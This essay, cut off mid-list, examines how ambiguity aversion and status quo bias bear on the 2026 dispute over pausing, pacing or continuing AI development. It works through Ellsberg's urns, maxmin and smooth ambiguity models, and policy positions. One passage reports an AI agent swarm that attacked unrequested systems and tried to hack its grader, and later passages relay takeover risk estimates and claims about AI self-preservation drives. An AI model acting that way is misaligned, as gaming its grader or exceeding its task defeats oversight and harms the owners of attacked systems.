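# Ambiguity aversion and status quo bias in the choice between pausing and continuing AI development

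## The choice between pausing, slowing and continuing AI development

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Status quo bias is a tendency to favour an option because it is the existing state of affairs. Both are relevant to the dispute over whether companies should keep building more capable artificial intelligence (AI), slow down, or stop, which became a major political issue in 2026. Nobody knows how likely a disaster is under any of these policies, and people disagree about which policy would depart from the status quo. A person's attitude to unknown odds, or to change in general, could therefore determine which policy they favour before they consider any arguments about AI. Few researchers have tested how these attitudes affect the choice about AI, and most claims about their effect are inferred from other decisions.

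### Three policies

Pausing means that developers stop building more capable AI systems, either temporarily or with no set end date. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Continued development means building more capable AI at the speed that companies and competition set. All three leave existing systems running, so the dispute is about future models.

The best-known early call for a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Thousands of people signed the letter, which asked AI companies to stop for six months. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten account of a debate on the subject later that year, that the organisers could not find one participant to defend the six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter.

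The doubts about a six-month pause still matter. Most people expected AI companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might have changed nothing. If it did delay training, chips would keep improving in the meantime, and companies would then jump forward all at once, with less chance to find and fix faults along the way. This problem is usually called compute overhang. The developers who cared most about safety would also be the most likely to comply, and the rest would catch up. The one real benefit was more time for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what their makers intend.

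Most of the debaters who wanted a pause favored different kinds. A "surgical" pause would begin just before AI became dangerous and end just before the nearest rival caught up. If China were two years behind, the pause would last slightly less than two years. A "regulatory" pause would last until governments had an agency able to vet new models. Others wanted a total stop. The surgical pause looks best in theory, but developers would need to know when danger is close and how long their lead is, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that they might know neither.

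### Who holds which position in late 2026

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues for pacing AI development in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026). Under his plan, companies could keep training new models but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

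Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the speed of AI development. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could take over the whole internet.

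The September essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company gives independent evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance.

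Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the faults that researchers need to study, and he believes a year or two of extra time, well used, would greatly reduce the danger.

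Taken alone, that argument supports a pause at least as well as it supports pacing, since a pause would provide more of the time it values. In the November essay, Amodei gives separate reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The first reason is a doubt about whether a pause would work, the second concerns what a pause would postpone, and the third is a belief that the chance of catastrophe is small or that developers can make it small.

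He also outlines legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would control the pace of frontier development and set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones.

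The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, responded the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed much of the proposed legislation but called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. He argues that a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and that negotiators should then try very hard for an international slowdown. American companies should resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. The crux is how long safety will take. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei also starts from the fear of losing to China, but he concludes that the United States should not stop.

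The group also put numbers on how much the pacing measures would delay AI.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, and they assume that companies maintain the waiting periods throughout. For a six-week delay to a single large training run, while other research continues, Lifland estimates a median of only two or three extra days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though he suspects this is slightly too low. If the estimates are anywhere near right, some policies called "pacing" are hard to distinguish from continued development, so we learn little about someone's position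 from their support for pacing.

At a New York conference in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more reliable and secure. Hendrycks said that he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". His objection is about the harm a pause could do, and it would apply even if Hendrycks were right about the danger.

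President Donald Trump is the most powerful opponent of slowing down. His main objection is that China would gain. "Whoever wins AI wins", he told reporters in September, according to Superville and Tang's Associated Press report, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Two weeks later, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports, he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. He also doubts the danger, and in the same remarks he likened fears about AI to what he calls the hoax of global warming. A person could accept the point about China and still think the danger grave, as Amodei does.

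Proposals to slow AI development have drawn suspicion in both the United States and China. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, notes that Chinese state media described them as an American strategy of containment, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

Trump accepts some safeguards. In late September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei signed it and called it only a start. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that when Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November,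 Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Such guardrails are compatible with full speed, so of these positions his remains the closest to continued development.

Slowing down has some support within the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both agreed with Amodei's September call, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that 1,134 laboratory employees signed a July letter urging the government to create ways of controlling the speed of AI progress. Superville and Tang report that David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the executives that they set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they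 did not want it. The executives would presumably reply that a company that slows down alone mostly gives up its place to a competitor, which is why their proposals rely so heavily on coordination.

### Expected value and a running example

The usual tool for comparing options with uncertain outcomes is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A ticket with a one in ten chance of paying £50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £5.

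A choice involves risk when the probabilities of its outcomes are known, as in roulette, and ambiguity when they are unknown or known only within a range.

The choice about AI development involves much ambiguity. Amodei thinks the right decisions can make the risks "very small". In 2023, Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent on Astral Codex Ten. Trump speaks of things that "won't happen". There is no long record of past cases, as there is for the spins of a roulette wheel, to show which of them is right.

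In a simple example, catastrophe has a value of 0 and the benefits of advanced AI, safely achieved, have a value of 100. Continuing development yields 0 with probability *p* and 100 otherwise, where *p* is known only to lie between 0.02 and 0.30.

In the first version of the example, pausing has a guaranteed value of 80. It avoids catastrophe but delays the benefits, and in the meantime people die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

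Version two no longer assumes that a pause is safe. The pause yields 92 if it works and 32 if it fails, and the probability of failure, *q*, is between 0 and 0.4. Failure might mean that a rival catches up in secret, or that progress speeds up sharply when the pause ends. A world without advanced AI may also be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that such a world comes to ruin or declines steeply within a century, from causes such as engineered diseases.

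| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected value | At the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing | 100, or 0 with probability *p* | 100 − 100*p* | 84 (*p* = 0.16) |
| Pausing, version one | 80 for certain | 80 | 80 |
| Pausing, version two | 92, or 32 with probability *q* | 92 − 60*q* | 80 (*q* = 0.2) |

Someone with no reason to lean towards either end of a range might use its midpoint. Continuing is then worth 84 and pausing 80 in both versions.

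All of these numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and were chosen to put the two options close together so that a small change can reverse the ranking. In version one, the ranking reverses when *p* reaches 0.20, well inside its range. In version two, the threshold depends on *q*. If a pause cannot fail, pausing is better when *p* exceeds 0.08. If the probability of failure is 0.4, *p* would have to exceed 0.32, which is outside its range, so continuing is better for every value in that range.

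The value of 80 for a sure pause is also somewhat doubtful. It implies that the pause is exactly as good as a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of safe benefits and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, which many people would refuse. The values on this scale already include a person's ordinary dislike of risk, so someone who would tolerate at most a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe should value the sure pause at 95. That person would prefer pausing to continuing at the midpoint, even without any special attitude to unknown probabilities or to change.

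Amodei would object to the example for a different reason. He rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the chance depends on how carefully developers build. The example can allow for this if *p* is the chance of catastrophe given the speed and care that competition allows. Pacing would then be a third option, with a lower *p* and a somewhat later reward, but two options are enough to show how the attitudes affect the choice.

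Continuing leads by 4 points out of 100, but nobody is sure of the probabilities behind that lead. Attitudes that might overturn the ranking include ambiguity aversion (a dislike of unknown probabilities), status quo bias (an attachment to whatever already exists), and loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size). Their effect may be different if the pause is itself a gamble.

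## Ambiguity aversion and how it is modelled

The classic demonstration of ambiguity aversion comes from Daniel Ellsberg. His paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) responded to a set of axioms for rational choice proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage. Anyone who obeys the axioms acts as if every uncertain event had a definite probability, even an event for which there are no statistics. Ellsberg described two simple problems in which many sensible people do not act that way.

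### Ellsberg's two problems

The first problem has two urns, each holding 100 balls. Urn I contains an unknown number of red balls, from 0 to 100, and the rest are black. Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. A player bets on a colour and wins $100 if they draw a ball of that colour. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, whichever urn they draw from. But they would rather draw from Urn II whether the bet is on red or black.

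No assignment of probabilities is consistent with both choices. Preferring Urn II for a bet on red implies that the player thinks a red ball from Urn I has a probability below 0.5, and preferring it for a bet on black implies the same about a black ball. The two probabilities would then add up to less than 1, but they must add up to 1 because every ball in Urn I is red or black.

The second problem uses only one urn, with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. The player chooses between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

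| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people choose A and then D. Choosing A over B implies a belief that red is more probable than black. Choosing D over C implies a belief that "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", and therefore that black is more probable than red. The two choices contradict each other if they reflect beliefs about probability, but they make sense as a preference for bets with known odds.

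They also break one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, which says that if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, that amount should not affect the choice between them. A and B both pay nothing on yellow, and C and D both pay $100 on yellow. Without the yellow column, the choice between C and D is the same as the choice between A and B.

Ellsberg mostly asked economists and statisticians about imaginary bets and gave no counts of their answers, so this was not an experiment in the modern sense. He was impressed that people kept to their choices after he had pointed out the contradiction. Savage himself was one of them. Others, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms, and a small minority consistently preferred the unknown odds. Many people accepted slightly worse odds in order to know them, and still bet on red from Urn II when it held 49 red balls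 and 51 black.

### Risk aversion and pessimism

Risk aversion cannot explain these choices. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so risk aversion affects the value of a given chance of $100 in the same way for every bet, and gives no reason to prefer a known chance to an unknown one. Ambiguity aversion is the part of the preference for known odds that risk aversion does not explain.

A fixed pessimistic belief about the urn does not explain the usual choices either. A pessimist who suspects that the urn holds few black balls would choose A over B, but would also choose C over D, since C loses only on black. Pessimism could explain both usual choices only if the pessimist believed that the urn's contents changed to make whichever bet they chose likely to lose. In Ellsberg's account, cautious people give the worst outcomes extra weight "without actually expecting the worst", in the words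 of RAND's summary of his paper.

The same distinction applies to AI. In version one of the running example, a pause is worth a sure 80. Suppose one person wants a pause because they think that *p*, the chance of catastrophe, is 0.30. Continuing is then worth only 70, so expected value alone favours a pause. Another person's best estimate is 0.16, and they would continue if they were sure of it, but they want a pause because *p* might be as high as 0.30. Only the second person is ambiguity averse, but pollsters who asked only whether they supported a pause could not tell them apart.

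Ellsberg thought ambiguity could be high even when there was plenty of evidence, if the evidence was unreliable or the experts disagreed. His examples included the results of research and development and the performance of a new president. The chance of an AI catastrophe also seems highly ambiguous, given how much Amodei and Trump disagree about it.

### The worst-case rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, turned this kind of caution into an exact rule. Instead of one probability for each event, the decision-maker has a set *C* of admissible probability assignments. The value of an option *f* is

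*V*(*f*) = the minimum, over all *P* in *C*, of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)]

where *u* is the value of each outcome and E*ₚ* means the expected value calculated with the probabilities *P*. The person calculates an option's expected value under every admissible assignment, keeps the lowest result, and then picks the option whose lowest result is highest. Economists call this maxmin expected utility. It reproduces the usual choices in Ellsberg's second problem: the worst chance of winning is 1/3 for A and 0 for B, and 2/3 for D and 1/3 for C.

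Two of the axioms behind the rule are distinctive. The first, uncertainty aversion, concerns hedging. Suppose a player is indifferent between betting on red and on black from Urn I. Letting a fair coin decide the colour would make the chance of winning exactly one half, whatever the urn held. The axiom requires the player to like this mixture at least as much as either bet alone. The second, certainty-independence, requires that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never changes which one the player prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies these axioms, along with standard ones such as transitivity, if and only if they choose as if following the worst-case rule.

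In version one, continuing is worth between 70 and 98, depending on *p*, so the worst-case rule compares 70 with 80 and favours the pause. If everybody knew that *p* was exactly 0.16, the rule would favour continuing, by 84 to 80. (The comparison changes if the pause has unknown odds of its own, as in version two.)

The worst-case rule is easy to confuse with a cruder one, which compares the options' worst outcomes and ignores probabilities. The worst outcome of continuing is catastrophe, so the crude rule would favour a sure pause even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. It also doesn't explain Ellsberg's results, because all of his bets have the same worst outcome, $0. The worst-case rule does use probabilities, so it would favour continuing if nobody could reasonably put *p* above 0.19.

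But the rule uses only the highest estimate in the range. Evidence that *p* might be as low as 0.001 would not change the decision, while one more credible estimate at the top could reverse it. If Scott Alexander's 2023 figure of about 20 per cent were the highest admissible estimate, the two options would rank exactly equal. People who follow this rule will therefore argue about which alarming estimates to take seriously, and the rule gives them no way to settle that.

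### Less extreme models

Ellsberg objected to using the lowest value alone, since that throws away whatever evidence a person has about which probabilities are more plausible. He proposed combining it with the expected value under the person's best estimate:

*ρ* × (value under the best estimate) + (1 − *ρ*) × (lowest value)

Here *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. With 0.16 as the best estimate, continuing is worth 84*ρ* + 70(1 − *ρ*), and the person prefers the pause if *ρ* is below about 0.71. More research could therefore lead people to prefer continuing by making them surer of the estimate, even if the estimate stays the same.

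The next model weights the worst and best cases, an idea that goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in the early 1950s. If *w* is the weight on the worst case, an option is worth

*w* × (lowest value) + (1 − *w*) × (highest value)

Continuing is then worth 70*w* + 98(1 − *w*), or 98 − 28*w*, which falls below 80 once *w* exceeds about 0.64. A weight of 1 gives the worst-case rule, and a weight of 0.5 gives the midpoint value of 84. Weights below 0.5 describe ambiguity seeking, in which unknown odds make an option more attractive. In this example, a weight only slightly above 0.5 does not justify a pause.

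Under both the worst-case rule and the weighted version, it is unclear whether the range of probabilities reflects a person's beliefs or their caution. Suppose that one person admits values of *p* up to 0.30 and another stops at 0.18. Under the worst-case rule the first pauses and the second continues, since continuing is worth at least 82 to the second person. They may have different beliefs about AI, or they may have the same beliefs and the first may be more cautious about what to rule out. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji criticised the worst-case rule on these grounds in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (2002; final version in *Econometrica*, 2005), and proposed a model that separates beliefs from attitudes to ambiguity.

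Their formula is

*V*(*f*) = E*_μ*[*φ*(E*_π*[*u*(*f*)])]

The calculation starts with the innermost term, the option's expected value under each candidate set of probabilities *π*. It then applies a function *φ* to each of these values and averages the results, using weights *μ* that represent how likely the person thinks each candidate is to be the right one. The shape of *φ* represents how the person feels about not knowing which candidate is right. If *φ* is a straight line, the model gives ordinary expected value. If *φ* is concave, meaning that it flattens out as values rise, a drop in expected value lowers *φ* by more than an equal rise increases it, and the person is ambiguity averse. As the aversion grows without limit, the model approaches the worst-case rule.

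If *p* is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.30, continuing is worth either 98 or 70. When *φ* is the natural logarithm, the transformed values are 4.585 and 4.248. Their average is 4.417, which is the logarithm of 82.8, so continuing is as good as a certain 82.8 and better than pausing. With the more averse function *φ*(*x*) = −*x*^(−3), the same steps give about 79.5, and pausing is slightly better. For functions of this form, the preference switches from continuing to pausing when the power falls to about −2.5.

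Numbers like these are hard to judge without a comparison. Suppose that an option's expected value is equally likely to be 50 or 100. A person with the logarithmic function would accept a sure 70.7 in exchange for it, while a person with the more averse function would accept a sure 60.6, giving up more than 14 points of the average value of 75 just to be rid of the ambiguity. That is a strong aversion, and in version one it is only just enough to bring about a pause. (These functions assume a scale on which catastrophe is worth 0. On a different scale, the same attitude would need a different function.)

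The decision also depends on the weights *μ*. A person with no ambiguity aversion would pause if they thought 0.30 was more than about 64 per cent likely to be the right figure. The logarithmic function lowers that threshold to about 60 per cent, and the more averse function lowers it to about 48 per cent. Moderate ambiguity aversion therefore changes the decision only for people who were already close to pausing.

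Klibanoff and his co-authors give the example of a manager who asks several experts for the chance that a venture will succeed, gets different answers, and has some view of how credible each expert is. A government deciding on AI policy is in much the same position. The smooth model lets it debate the experts' credibility separately from how cautious to be when they disagree, which seems a real advantage over the worst-case rule. But somebody has to put numbers on that credibility, and a person who cannot say how likely an expert is to be right may find this no easier than naming a single value of *p*.

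### How common ambiguity aversion is

Economists long treated ambiguity aversion as close to universal, mainly because hundreds of experiments had repeated Ellsberg's urn problems and found it. Most of those experiments offered a moderate chance of winning something. *Ambiguity Attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) reviews the experimental literature and reports a more complicated pattern when researchers vary the bet. People tend to avoid ambiguity when a gain is fairly likely or a loss is unlikely, and to seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is fairly likely.

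*Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) tested this pattern with a single design. Each of 501 participants started with €20 and faced only one kind of bet. The known bag held 100 coloured chips in stated proportions. The other bag held 100 chips in two or ten possible colours, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew the mix. Participants chose their own colour before they heard the rules, so nobody could have rigged the bag against them.

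Participants first chose directly between the two bags. They then made nine choices in which the odds in the known bag changed step by step. These choices showed which known probability they considered as good as the unknown one. Someone who treated an unknown 50 per cent chance of a gain like a known 43 per cent chance, for instance, was ambiguity averse.

| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Roughly neutral on the list | Chose the unknown bag, neutral people excluded |
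|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 62.9% | 15.4% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 77.5% | 64.7% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 28.0% |

Most participants were close to neutral in every row, though some may have had a mild preference that the list was too coarse to detect. In the full sample, only the first bet, Ellsberg's own, produced ambiguity aversion, and the result of the direct choice was statistically weak. The fourfold pattern appears only in the last column, which is based on 17 to 26 people per bet. The published version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), has a milder title but also reports aversion for moderately likely gains and mostly neutrality or ambiguity seeking elsewhere.

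Other research supports some or all of the pattern. L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion in every country for gains, but much less of it for losses. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found all four parts of the pattern in two experiments that used movements in stock indices instead of coloured chips. Their result is relevant here because stock indices, like AI development, are uncertain without anyone having hidden the odds.

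People probably show this pattern because they do not distinguish sharply enough between probabilities they are unsure of. They treat an uncertain 10 per cent as somewhat higher than it is and an uncertain 90 per cent as somewhat lower, which makes unlikely gains attractive and unlikely losses frightening. Researchers call this likelihood insensitivity. *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2022) measures it separately from ambiguity aversion, using six rounds of questions about financial markets and climate change put to a broad population sample. Someone could therefore be wary of a small, vague chance of disaster without generally disliking ambiguity.

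### Ambiguity and a small chance of catastrophe

If the fourfold pattern holds for AI, it predicts that people will be averse to continuing in version one. Continuing can be described as a likely gain (a 70 to 98 per cent chance of great benefits) or as an unlikely loss (a 2 to 30 per cent chance of catastrophe), and people tend to avoid ambiguity in both cases.

The prediction reverses for anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely. A person who puts the chance at around 80 per cent faces a likely loss, and vague odds leave room for hope that it won't happen. Attitudes to ambiguity may therefore give the people most frightened of AI the least reason to pause. These people hardly need a further reason, because at 80 per cent continuing is worth only 20 on the example's scale.

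Whether typical ambiguity aversion is strong enough to favour a pause depends partly on how researchers measure it. In the bag with two possible colours, the unknown chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, the median participant treated it like a known chance of 0.48, which corresponds to a weight of 0.52 on the worst case. Among participants who were not neutral, the median was 0.43, which corresponds to a weight of 0.57. Both weights are below the 0.64 needed for a pause. But their paper mentions earlier studies with answers of around 0.3, and the corresponding weight of 0.7 would be enough.

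The result differs again for unlikely losses. The non-neutral participants who faced a 10 per cent chance of losing €20 treated the unknown chance like a known chance of 15 per cent. If they added the same five percentage points to a 16 per cent chance of catastrophe, continuing would be worth 79 and they would pause. However, this estimate comes from 24 people, and the median across everyone who faced that bet was 9 per cent, which is slightly below 10 per cent rather than above it.

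One of the mixed bets in the experiment resembles continued AI development more closely than any of these. It offered a 90 per cent chance of winning €10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing €10. In the direct choice, 58 per cent of participants took the unknown bag, which was not statistically different from an even split. On the list, the same group was significantly ambiguity averse, with a median of 12 per cent for the chance of loss. Because the preference changed direction when the question changed, it is a poor basis for predicting how people would choose between AI policies.

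A further problem is that losing €20 in a laboratory has little in common with a permanent catastrophe shared by everybody. Ambiguity attitudes do not carry over reliably even to less dramatic decisions. Trautmann and van de Kuilen found mixed results on whether laboratory measures are related to behaviour outside the laboratory. It would be reasonable to expect some aversion to an unknown chance of catastrophe, but not to use these experiments to set its strength in a model of the pause.

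### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Ellsberg anticipated the obvious objection that a cautious person counts the bad possibilities twice. The best estimate of *p* already accounts for the chance that *p* is high, so giving that chance extra weight seems like a mistake. His cautious decision-maker replies that the estimate rests on very little evidence, and that when the stakes are high it makes sense to prefer options whose value does not depend much on the estimate. Ellsberg also saw no obvious reason why such a person would do worse in the long run. This long-run argument is of limited help with AI, where there may be only one decision and so no chance for results to average out.

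Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as letting sunk costs affect a decision or refusing free information.

Ellsberg's second urn shows how this happens. A player who follows the worst-case rule chooses D, the bet on black or yellow, because it wins with a probability of exactly 2/3. Somebody then draws the ball, announces that it is not yellow, and lets the player switch to C. Depending on what was in the urn, the probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and that of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the player switches to C, the bet they had rejected.

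The player has three ways to respond, and each has a cost:

- They can switch, and so abandon a plan because of news that they knew might come.
- They can stay with black. But a player who started with A and B, where yellow paid nothing, would choose red at this point. The only difference is a prize for yellow that neither player can now win, so the choice depends on something that no longer matters.
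- They can ask not to hear the announcement. Before the draw, D guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. If the player knows that they will switch on hearing "not yellow", they effectively hold C, whose worst case is 1/3. They would pay to stay ignorant.

The same thing can happen with AI safety testing. Suppose everyone agrees that continuing has a 16 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so continuing is worth 84, more than the 80 from a sure pause. An evaluator offers a free test that reports whether continuing would be safe or dangerous. People know only that the test's chance of being right, in either case, is between 40 and 90 per cent.

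If the report is "dangerous", the probability of catastrophe rises to between 0.11 and 0.63. If the report is "safe", the probability is between 0.02 and 0.22, because the test might be worse than a coin toss. Both ranges extend above 0.20, so a person who follows the worst-case rule will pause whatever the result. They know this in advance and currently prefer to continue, so they would rather not have the test. Someone who assumed the test was right 65 per cent of the time would continue after "safe" and pause after "dangerous", and would expect to gain about 2.4 points from having the test.

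This looks damaging because most proposals for pacing AI development rely on outside evaluators whose tests are new and of uncertain quality. But if the test is certain to be right at least 57 per cent of the time, the person would follow its results and do at least as well as without it under every admissible assumption, so the worst-case rule gives no reason to refuse it. The rule therefore leads people to refuse tests that might be close to worthless, which is less absurd than refusing information in general. Even so, a sensible person would ignore a worthless test, and a follower of the worst-case rule can do that only by committing to a plan beforehand.

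Al-Najjar and Weinstein also doubt that the sets of probabilities in these models represent beliefs in any ordinary sense, partly because the models lack a satisfactory account of how the sets should change with new evidence. This objection also matters in practice, because governments would revisit the decision to pause or continue every few months as new AI systems appear.

Several decision theorists replied in a special issue of *Economics and Philosophy*. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, accepts part of the criticism but denies that consistency should always come first. In his view, rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness, which means choosing options that do reasonably well across the admissible probabilities, and this aim can give people good reason to break some of the usual consistency conditions. He also warns against using the formulas to infer how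 people think, since someone whose choices fit the worst-case rule need not be thinking about the worst case.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler replied in the same issue that it can be more rational to admit having no exact probability than to pretend to have one. Savage's axioms keep a person's choices consistent with one another, but they do not make the underlying probabilities better founded. A person could choose a probability of 0.16 arbitrarily and act on it consistently for years without being able to explain why it should not be 0.25.

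Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, call a choice objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every admissible probability. They call it subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. In version one, neither option is objectively rational, because continuing is better when *p* is below 0.20 and worse when it is above. Pausing is subjectively rational. On this account, pausing under the worst-case rule is defensible, but someone who pauses cannot show that a person who continues has made a mistake. Other rules can also settle such a case, including the inertia rule, which keeps the default.

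## Which option has the unknown probabilities

In version one of the running example, the worst-case rule favours pausing because only continuing has unknown odds. The claim that people who dislike ambiguity should want a pause depends on this assumption. But a real pause could fail, and nobody knows how likely that is.

### The odds of an AI catastrophe

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy estimates a 99 per cent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, believes the chance is effectively zero. Field (2025) cites both views in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which reports a survey of 111 AI experts conducted to find out why views differ so much.

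The experts' answers formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The first group knew less about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The most worried experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

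Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed answered the survey, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship. The survey also can't establish whether reading about safety causes worry or results from it. The camps overlap too. Of the respondents, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

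Some of the disagreement has probably shrunk since the survey, in which 42 per cent thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. The dispute about control is harder to settle, because tests on today's models are only indirect evidence about much more capable ones.

More recent estimates also differ widely. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a lecture in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and that even Donald Trump could not stop them. He puts the chance of this at about 10 per cent in the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at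 about 10%*) and, if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, near 50 per cent within three years (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gives a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, September 2026). He was speaking of the next ten years and considers current risks low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

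These figures are hard to compare because Christiano and Hubinger are estimating different events over different periods, and people might survive a takeover. The different time periods also don't fully explain the gap between Christiano's own two figures. A constant risk of 10 per cent a year would add up to about 27 per cent over three years, so he must expect the danger to grow, the companies' behaviour to matter a great deal, or both.

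Different definitions therefore explain part of the spread, but much real disagreement remains, and no track record shows whose judgement to trust. That makes the odds ambiguous for a government that has to act on them, even if each expert is confident. The range of 0.02 to 0.30 in the running example is fairly narrow compared with the spread of expert estimates.

### The odds that a pause works

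The result of a pause depends first on what rivals do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing brings a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would harm both. Pausing is safe in itself, but makes a country less likely to win. There are four possible outcomes, depending on how far apart the countries are and how they weigh catastrophe against losing:

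- If both governments fear catastrophe enough, both pause.
- If the countries are nearly level and fear losing more, both race.
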